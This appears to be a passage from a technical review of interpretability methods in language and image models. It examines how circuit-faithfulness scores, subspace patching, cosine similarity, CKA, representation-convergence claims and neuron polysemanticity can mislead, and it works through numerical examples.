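Wu, Tonin and Cevher offer a less worrying explanation for the extreme scores. The formula divides by the difference between the full model and the empty circuit, which is almost zero on some prompts. If that difference is 0.05, a circuit that is off by 0.5 changes faithfulness by 10, or 1,000 percentage points. If the difference is 5, the same error changes faithfulness by only 0.1.

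To test this explanation, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Extreme scores still occurred, so averaging over prompts that need different circuits can't be the only cause. The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the score's denominator was small, even though the circuit's output was usually closer to the full model's on those prompts. This pattern held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. It is good evidence that an extreme percentage doesn't necessarily mean the circuit failed badly, but it doesn't explain why the typical score changes with the type of ablation. Reporting the unscaled difference alongside the percentage would help readers tell these problems apart.

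A score can also hide components that oppose the right answer. The indirect-object circuit includes two heads that lower the right name's logit. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, the right name's probability fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

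Which word the researchers corrupt also determines which heads they find. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, almost every combination of corruption and score revealed all three. This shows that one corruption can miss a large part of a circuit. It doesn't suggest that the heads detected in the first experiment were false discoveries, since they all belonged to the published circuit.

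### Repeating the search for a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated the search for a circuit on slightly different data, instead of keeping the circuit fixed and changing the test as in the examples so far. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects and completing a date range with a later year. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

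The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72 of them. The index was 0.79 for new data from the same generator and 0.80 for reworded prompts. Some of the variation comes from the fast approximations that researchers use to score connections in large models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small. The exact effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. For a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

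Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared (an index of 0.086). Yet the circuits' answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. This is the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues showed in XOR networks, here appearing in a real language model, although noisy estimates could also explain some of the difference between the circuits.

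The indirect-object results for the same model are weaker evidence. Two settings gave circuits with only one connection in common, but the circuits had just 9 and 6 connections. All the circuits in that comparison also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A difference between two circuits is not very informative if neither reproduces the behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that researchers report the average overlap from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core could fall below 0.8 because its minor connections change.

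A better way to score connections can reduce some of the instability. The usual method multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher divide the change into small steps and weight the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed. Across samples of 1,000 prompts with the same wording, the circuits found this way overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method.

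Differences in wording are harder to remove. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found for reworded prompts is not directly comparable, because they did not reword the subject–verb prompts and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Averaging over many templates can produce a stable circuit that no single prompt uses. Researchers who describe "the circuit for agreement" should therefore name the templates they used or show that the same circuit works for each template.

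### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch one direction within a component instead of the whole component. If *a* is the activation on the current prompt, *a*′ the activation on another prompt and *v* a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}}=a+(v\cdot a'-v\cdot a)\,v$$

This replaces the amount of *v* in the activation and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as expected even if the model doesn't normally use *v* to represent the concept.

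Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It has three internal values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

The direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third value. With an input of 1, the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching along *v* from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the third value had been patched. The first value has no effect on the output, but its difference between the runs causes the patch to change the second value, which is normally inactive.

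Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained a direction to switch the model's preference from the right name to the wrong one. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, where 100% would remove the preference entirely. But the MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patched along the rest, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the method can also find directions that pass the test.

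They also proved that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. A ROME edit could therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the patches reveal real facts about how a network responds, which a good method should be able to find. They also argue that the test rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, for example, the third value carries the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part with no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with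 this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The internal values differ by (4, 0, 4), so their components along this direction differ by 4/√5, and each unit along it adds √5 to the output. The output therefore rises by 4, from 1 to 5, and the accepted direction passes. Rescaling removes the objection here, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues say it would make their objection stronger. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes once its remainder has a length of 1, so the small network can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones.

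Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object in their reply that the GPT-2 result is weak. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while they report success rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They conclude that Makelov and colleagues failed to find a relevant direction. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually contribute to one answer. If a single component can remove half of the model's preference for an answer, three such components could together reverse the answer, though none could alone.

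The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that such directions are probably common. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of "real" direction in the copying network is arbitrary, because rotating the internal values turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the input. They argue that this reasoning doesn't extend to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix values from separate components. The patch is sound evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but poor evidence that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, particularly when patching the whole layer has no similar effect.

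### Backup components

Patching one direction can overstate a component's importance by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Ablation can understate it, because when researchers remove one component, a later one that usually contributes little may compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect", a term from McGrath and colleagues.

Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing. If A is missing, B adds 2.5. The table shows the results different interventions would give.

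| Intervention | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.5 |
| Ablate B | 0 |
| Ablate both | 3 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its normal output | 3 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters much. The figure of 0.5 correctly estimates how much worse the model would perform without A, but greatly underestimates A's contribution when the model works normally. Ablating A while holding B at its usual output measures that contribution. Ablating both heads shows that the model needs at least one of them, but doesn't by itself show which one the model uses in an ordinary run.

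Restoring activations can reveal components that ablation misses. In the earlier network where nodes A and B both copy the input and either is enough for an output of 1, ablating A doesn't change the output because B remains. But if the input is 0 and researchers set A to the value it has when the input is 1, the output changes to 1. If the output instead needs both nodes, ablating either one changes the output, but restoring only one does not. Researchers who only ablate will therefore tend to miss components that have a backup, and those who only restore will tend to miss components that work together.

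## Checking averages and similarity scores

Some findings rest on one number that summarises thousands of vectors, such as their average similarity. A few unusual entries can largely determine this number, and it can hide the difference between two similar-looking questions.

### The narrow cone

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

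Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of words in each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also had higher averages in later layers, with some exceptions. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores the context, had an average near 0. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

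Two years later, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) pointed out that cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so researchers can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Suppose two vectors both have 30 in one coordinate, and the rest of each vector is orthogonal to the rest of the other and has a squared length of 100. Their dot product is 30 × 30 = 900, and each vector has a squared length of 900 + 100 = 1,000. The cosine is 900/1,000 = 0.9, but it falls to 0 if we remove the shared coordinate.

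Real models are much like this example. The first four models in the table are transformers with 768 dimensions. Word2Vec and GloVe are older systems that give each word one fixed vector.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension (%) | Share from the next two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3 | 20.9 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3 | 28.2 |
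| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6 | 0.1 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5 | 19.1 |

A dimension with the same large value for every word raises all the similarities but hardly affects which pairs are most similar, whereas one that varies between words does more harm. If the coordinate in the example were 30 for half of the words and −30 for the rest, each pair would have a cosine of 0.9 or −0.9. The average would be about 0, so the space would appear to have no cone, even though one coordinate determined every comparison.

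Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, with one dimension removed, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one dimension removed and 23% with three removed. For Word2Vec, the figure stayed above 99%.

The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity can have much less influence on a model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant ones had very little effect on the predicted probabilities. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text, where attention sinks usually occur.

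Correcting for dominant dimensions also changed the accepted finding that a language model's last layers lose information about word meaning. Earlier researchers had concluded this because cosine similarities in those layers poorly matched people's ratings of how alike two words are. Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each dimension's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that no dimension could dominate. The match with human ratings then improved in almost every layer, and the later layers did about as well as the middle ones.

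### Whether the cone was an error

Ethayarajh's averages were sound, and Timkey and van Schijndel found high values too. Vectors that share a large component do lie in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel call the cone an artefact because it comes from a few dimensions, but the number of dimensions depends partly on the choice of axes. If we rotated all the vectors in the first example in the same way, the shared 30 would spread over many coordinates and every cosine would still be 0.9. The narrow cone is therefore a true finding about cosine similarity, but it is wrong to infer from it that GPT-2's last layer can hardly tell words apart.

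Ethayarajh had already guarded against part of this problem by subtracting the average for random words from each similarity. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does the same, because unrelated questions have an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Subtraction alone leaves the scale compressed. Suppose two related words share the coordinate of 30 and the rest of their vectors have a cosine of 0.6. Their overall cosine is (900 + 60)/1,000 = 0.96, only 0.06 above the baseline of 0.9. Dividing by the remaining range, 1 − 0.9, recovers the 0.6. But neither step would help in the example with 30 and −30, where the baseline is already 0.

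That example needs a measure of spread. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance of the vectors is spread across dimensions. A coordinate that is 30 in every vector has no variance, so it would not lower the score, but one that switches between 30 and −30 would. Another option is to compare the rank order of the entries in each vector instead of their sizes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that rank-based measures work better than cosine similarity when the vectors are crowded together.

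Keeping only the dominant directions causes the opposite problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 21 models and found some in which different languages seemed to share a representation. The analysis had kept only the directions with the most variance, which in these models meant two. The discarded directions still encoded the language of the text.

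### Whether transformers always have a cone

One early explanation was that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens away from the current context, which could move them all in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that process characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. All of them had a clearly raised average cosine in at least one layer. Most transformers trained on images did too, as did those trained on speech, where the average was at least 0.2 in every layer.

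Godey and colleagues also found that an untrained transformer block makes its inputs slightly more similar to each other. Adding a large common vector to the inputs made the block's attention sharper, meaning concentrated on fewer tokens. During BERT's training, the average query and average key moved along a shared line while attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues suggest that the need for sharp attention produces the cone.

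"Inherent" is too strong for this evidence. Two of the image transformers, ViT and MiT, had low averages throughout. Models without attention can also have a cone, as ELMo's hidden layers did in the original study. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case in Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. For the same model's outputs averaged over all tokens, the average cosine was 0.453, so the size of the effect also depends on which vector researchers use.

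Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for the cause in training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the vectors of frequent tokens move less during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues argue that training strengthens a few directions in which the vectors already vary, and that this may help the model by reducing the number of dimensions it has to use. The evidence so far suggests that transformers tend to develop a cone but don't have to, and that the cone is not necessarily a defect.

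### Comparing whole networks

Similar problems arise when researchers compare two networks. Neuron 5 in one network has no counterpart in the other, and the vectors may differ in length, so researchers can't compare them entry by entry. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing relationships between inputs. For each network, researchers subtract the average vector and make a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, then

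$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating a network's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the score (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

A few inputs can dominate CKA, just as a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. Researchers had found long runs of layers in large image classifiers whose representations were almost identical according to CKA. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images with very large activations. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random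 seed. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three networks tested, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

CKA gives so much weight to these images because it squares the variance along each direction. Suppose the direction separating the dominant images from the rest has a variance of 9 in both layers, and nine other directions have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated between the layers. The shared direction accounts for half of total variance, but CKA is 9²/(9² + 9 × 1²) = 81/90 = 0.9. The layers share a response to background colour, but a reader who sees only the score would probably assume that they share much more.

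### The claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. An image model processed the images, and a language model processed the captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. CKA also rose, though less clearly.

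*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons larger models get higher scores without being more alike. The first is width. Unrelated vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so each table of dot products has large values on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Two such tables are similar whatever the inputs mean. For independent random vectors, CKA is about *d*/(*d* + *n*), where *d* is the number of entries and *n* the number of inputs, which gives 0.8 for 4,096 entries and 1,024 inputs. Real vectors vary in fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

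The second is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffled analyses exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

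Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

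The calibration is itself a measurement choice, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it may have removed a real trend. The pair of layers with the best real match may not be the one with the highest score after shuffling. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a shuffled threshold of 0.10, and another scores 0.42 with a threshold of 0.40. Calibrated on its own, the first pair scores 0.40/0.90 = 0.44. Calibrating the maximum across pairs instead compares 0.50 with a threshold of at least 0.40, which gives at most 0.17. If larger models have more pairs like the second, their calibrated scores fall even though their best match has not changed.

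In the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, as Shi and colleagues had predicted from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues were right that raw scores exaggerate convergence, but it is still unclear whether overall arrangements converge.

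### How much the neighbours agree

Neighbour overlap survives calibration, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the set, and some have little to do with the item because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger sets for neighbours. The overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the set. Two models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept their overlap even in the larger sets.

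Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models group items into the same broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. For a photograph of a car, an image model may retrieve cars in the same pose, while a language model retrieves captions about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement on larger sets to the size of the set, since an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set. This explanation does not support the stronger claim that the models represent items in the same way, because identical representations would agree at every scale.

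Another dispute is whether the agreement is only local. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. The share of links that two models have in common also rose with model size after calibration, so You and colleagues argued that convergence extends to the whole space. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. Comparing the trees therefore mostly measures agreement between nearest neighbours again.

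You and colleagues have stronger evidence that the models do not agree on distances. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_1-\log d_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here τ sets the tolerance, and each distance is relative to the typical spread in its own model. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At τ = 0.01, only about 6% of the original agreement was left. The rise with model size also flattened out, which is more informative because scores have to fall as the test gets stricter.

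The captions are another limit, because five people describing the same photograph will mention different things. Even two identical models would represent it somewhat differently if given different descriptions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that correcting for this can change which model looks most aligned. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on a set of video clips.

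Caption quality also affects the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment stops rising with the newest language models, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it rises with performance again when the captions are clean and informative enough. The two results are compatible, since alignment can rise with performance and still remain coarse. After all these re-analyses, the evidence still supports the claim that image and language models agree far more often than chance on which things are broadly alike. None of the re-analyses shows that the models are approaching a single shared representation.

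### Two averages of the same attention

With attention, the choice of what to average over can reverse the answer. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, start with Kobayashi and colleagues' contribution length (attention weight times vector length) and average it over all the positions that attend to token *j*:

$$m^{h}_{j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,\lVert W_O^{h} v_j^{h}\rVert$$

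The result is an array with a row for each head *h* and a column for each token. Adding up each column shows how much attention that token receives from the whole model, and adding up each row shows how much that head contributes. Here is an invented example with two models that read the same three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Head's share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
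| Model A, head 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Model A, both heads | 6 | 2 | 2 | |
| Model B, head 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B, head 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Model B, both heads | 6 | 2 | 2 | |

The models' token totals agree perfectly but are divided very differently among their heads. Maiorca and colleagues found much the same pattern in 67 language models. On a given document, each model's token totals had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models, compared with 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. They had removed the average effect of a token's position, so the agreement does not come from every model giving higher totals to tokens near the start of the text. The agreement rose slightly when they ignored punctuation and spaces.

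The head totals depend on the model instead. Heads in different models don't correspond, so Maiorca and colleagues grouped them into ten bands by depth. One model's profile on half of the documents correlated at 0.99 with its profile on the other half. Between models with different architectures, the correlation was 0.37. With only ten bands, this method compares where in the network attention is strong and gives little information about individual heads.

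Someone asking whether attention is similar across models could therefore report either 0.87 or 0.37. The higher figure also doesn't mean that the models attend in the same way, because the first average discards which position attends to which token. A head that links objects to their verbs could give each token the same total attention as a head that attends to those verbs from every position.

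Maiorca and colleagues think that the models agree on tokens because they make similar predictions. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, two models with similar predictions are also sensitive to similar input tokens. In one Qwen model, the tokens' attention totals correlated at 0.635 with this sensitivity. Mamba has no attention, yet its sensitivities match the transformers' attention totals about as well as a transformer's sensitivities do. The shared pattern therefore seems to reflect which words matter for predicting the text more than anything specific to attention.

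A language model stores keys and values for earlier tokens and can discard some to save memory. Maiorca and colleagues used the head totals to decide how much each head should keep. With Qwen3-8B's storage cut to a sixteenth, this raised the score on a test of long texts from 46.5 to 73.3, compared with 95.4 with full storage. But it worked only when they measured attention while the model was repeating the document. Head totals measured during ordinary reading were an equally stable property of the model, but memory limits based on them did worse than the standard method.

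## A full example: whether single neurons can be understood

In late 2026, researchers re-examined one of the field's most widely accepted findings, that single neurons in a language model respond to too many unrelated things for anyone to understand them one at a time. Much later work depends on this finding, because if researchers can't understand single neurons, they have to study something else, such as the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence. By the end of November, two more re-examinations and several objections had followed.

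### The accepted view

A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied why a network might develop such neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference if most concepts are rare, because two that interfere will seldom occur together.

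They demonstrated the effect in a very small network that has to compress a list of concepts, *x*, into a shorter list of numbers, *h*, and then rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *b* is a list of learned constants. When concepts were active most of the time, the network stored only the most important ones, one for each number in *h*. When concepts were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with pairs in opposite directions.

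The simplest such pair stores two concepts in one number. Let *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first concept is active, at 0.8, *h* is 0.8 and the network rebuilds exactly (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.5, *h* is −0.5 and the network rebuilds exactly (0, 0.5). The network fails only when both are active. For example, (0.8, 0.5) gives *h* = 0.3, which the network rebuilds as (0.3, 0). If each concept is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000.

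Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far such results extend to real networks, but ratings of real neurons seemed to fit them. According to Cammarata, when Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that year, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity.

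Even a convincing explanation of a neuron could be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three datasets, one of them a collection of books. Across four datasets, the neurons they studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). The same problem arose with linear combinations of neurons, so studying learned directions instead would not by itself avoid it.

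### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent two concepts, with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons, so there is no superposition. A rotation would separate the concepts perfectly. If the network represented three concepts with two neurons, no rotation could separate them all.

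A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher has misdescribed its function. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have other, unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Superposition doesn't require neurons either. Elhage and colleagues note that it can occur in any vector whose individual entries have no special role, such as a word embedding or the residual stream. A model could therefore have superposition even if its neurons were easy to understand.

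### Re-reading the original examples

The 2026 dispute began with image models. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car neuron seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the required kind. If no later neuron recovers "car", the circuit is no longer evidence that the network stores it in the dog neurons.

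InceptionV1's last layer also seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained a new version of the same size on the same data, adding newer design features that help deep layers learn, and now considers 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If lack of space forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the smallest ones should have had the most confusing neurons.

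The retraining experiment is good evidence that much of the confusion in InceptionV1 came from its design. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things than an image classifier does.

For language models, Cammarata first separates positive from negative activations. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers. If *x* is the vector that enters the MLP, and *g*, *u* and *w* are vectors the neuron has learned, then

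$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \text{update}=a\,w$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so *g* · *x* works as a gate. When *g* · *x* is 4, the activation *a* is 7.9 if *u* · *x* is 2 and −7.9 if *u* · *x* is −2. When *g* · *x* is −4 and *u* · *x* is 2, the activation is only −0.14. A neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole".

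In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most offshoots to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job broadens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

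### Removing weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons by intervening on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few small MLPs, called experts, out of a larger set. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

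The result shows that researchers who want to explain the model's predictions can mostly concentrate on strong activations. It doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary, because the weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, and a neuron that can be ignored on one token may be essential on another. The strong activations may also be hard to understand, since a neuron could respond strongly to several unrelated things.

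To find out what those activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped texts into "modes" by the computation involved, so two texts that look unrelated to a person may belong to the same mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

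They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model, the judge, used each description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. The judge also predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted the predicted strong activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions helped a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

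The 73% is more informative than the 95%, because repairing the damage from an ablation is a harder test, in which the predicted activations have to replace the neuron's real ones inside the model. Random text is an easy comparison. It is unlikely to include many passages about Utah, so for a Colorado neuron the description "places in the western United States" might score as well as "Colorado". A high accuracy can also be misleading when activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it is strongly active and 95% of the rest. In a million ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

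### Measuring what a neuron adds

Both re-examinations are at least partly about when a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead measured what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Whatever activates it, a neuron can add only a positive or negative multiple of its fixed vector *w*. A neuron with very mixed inputs may therefore have a simple output.

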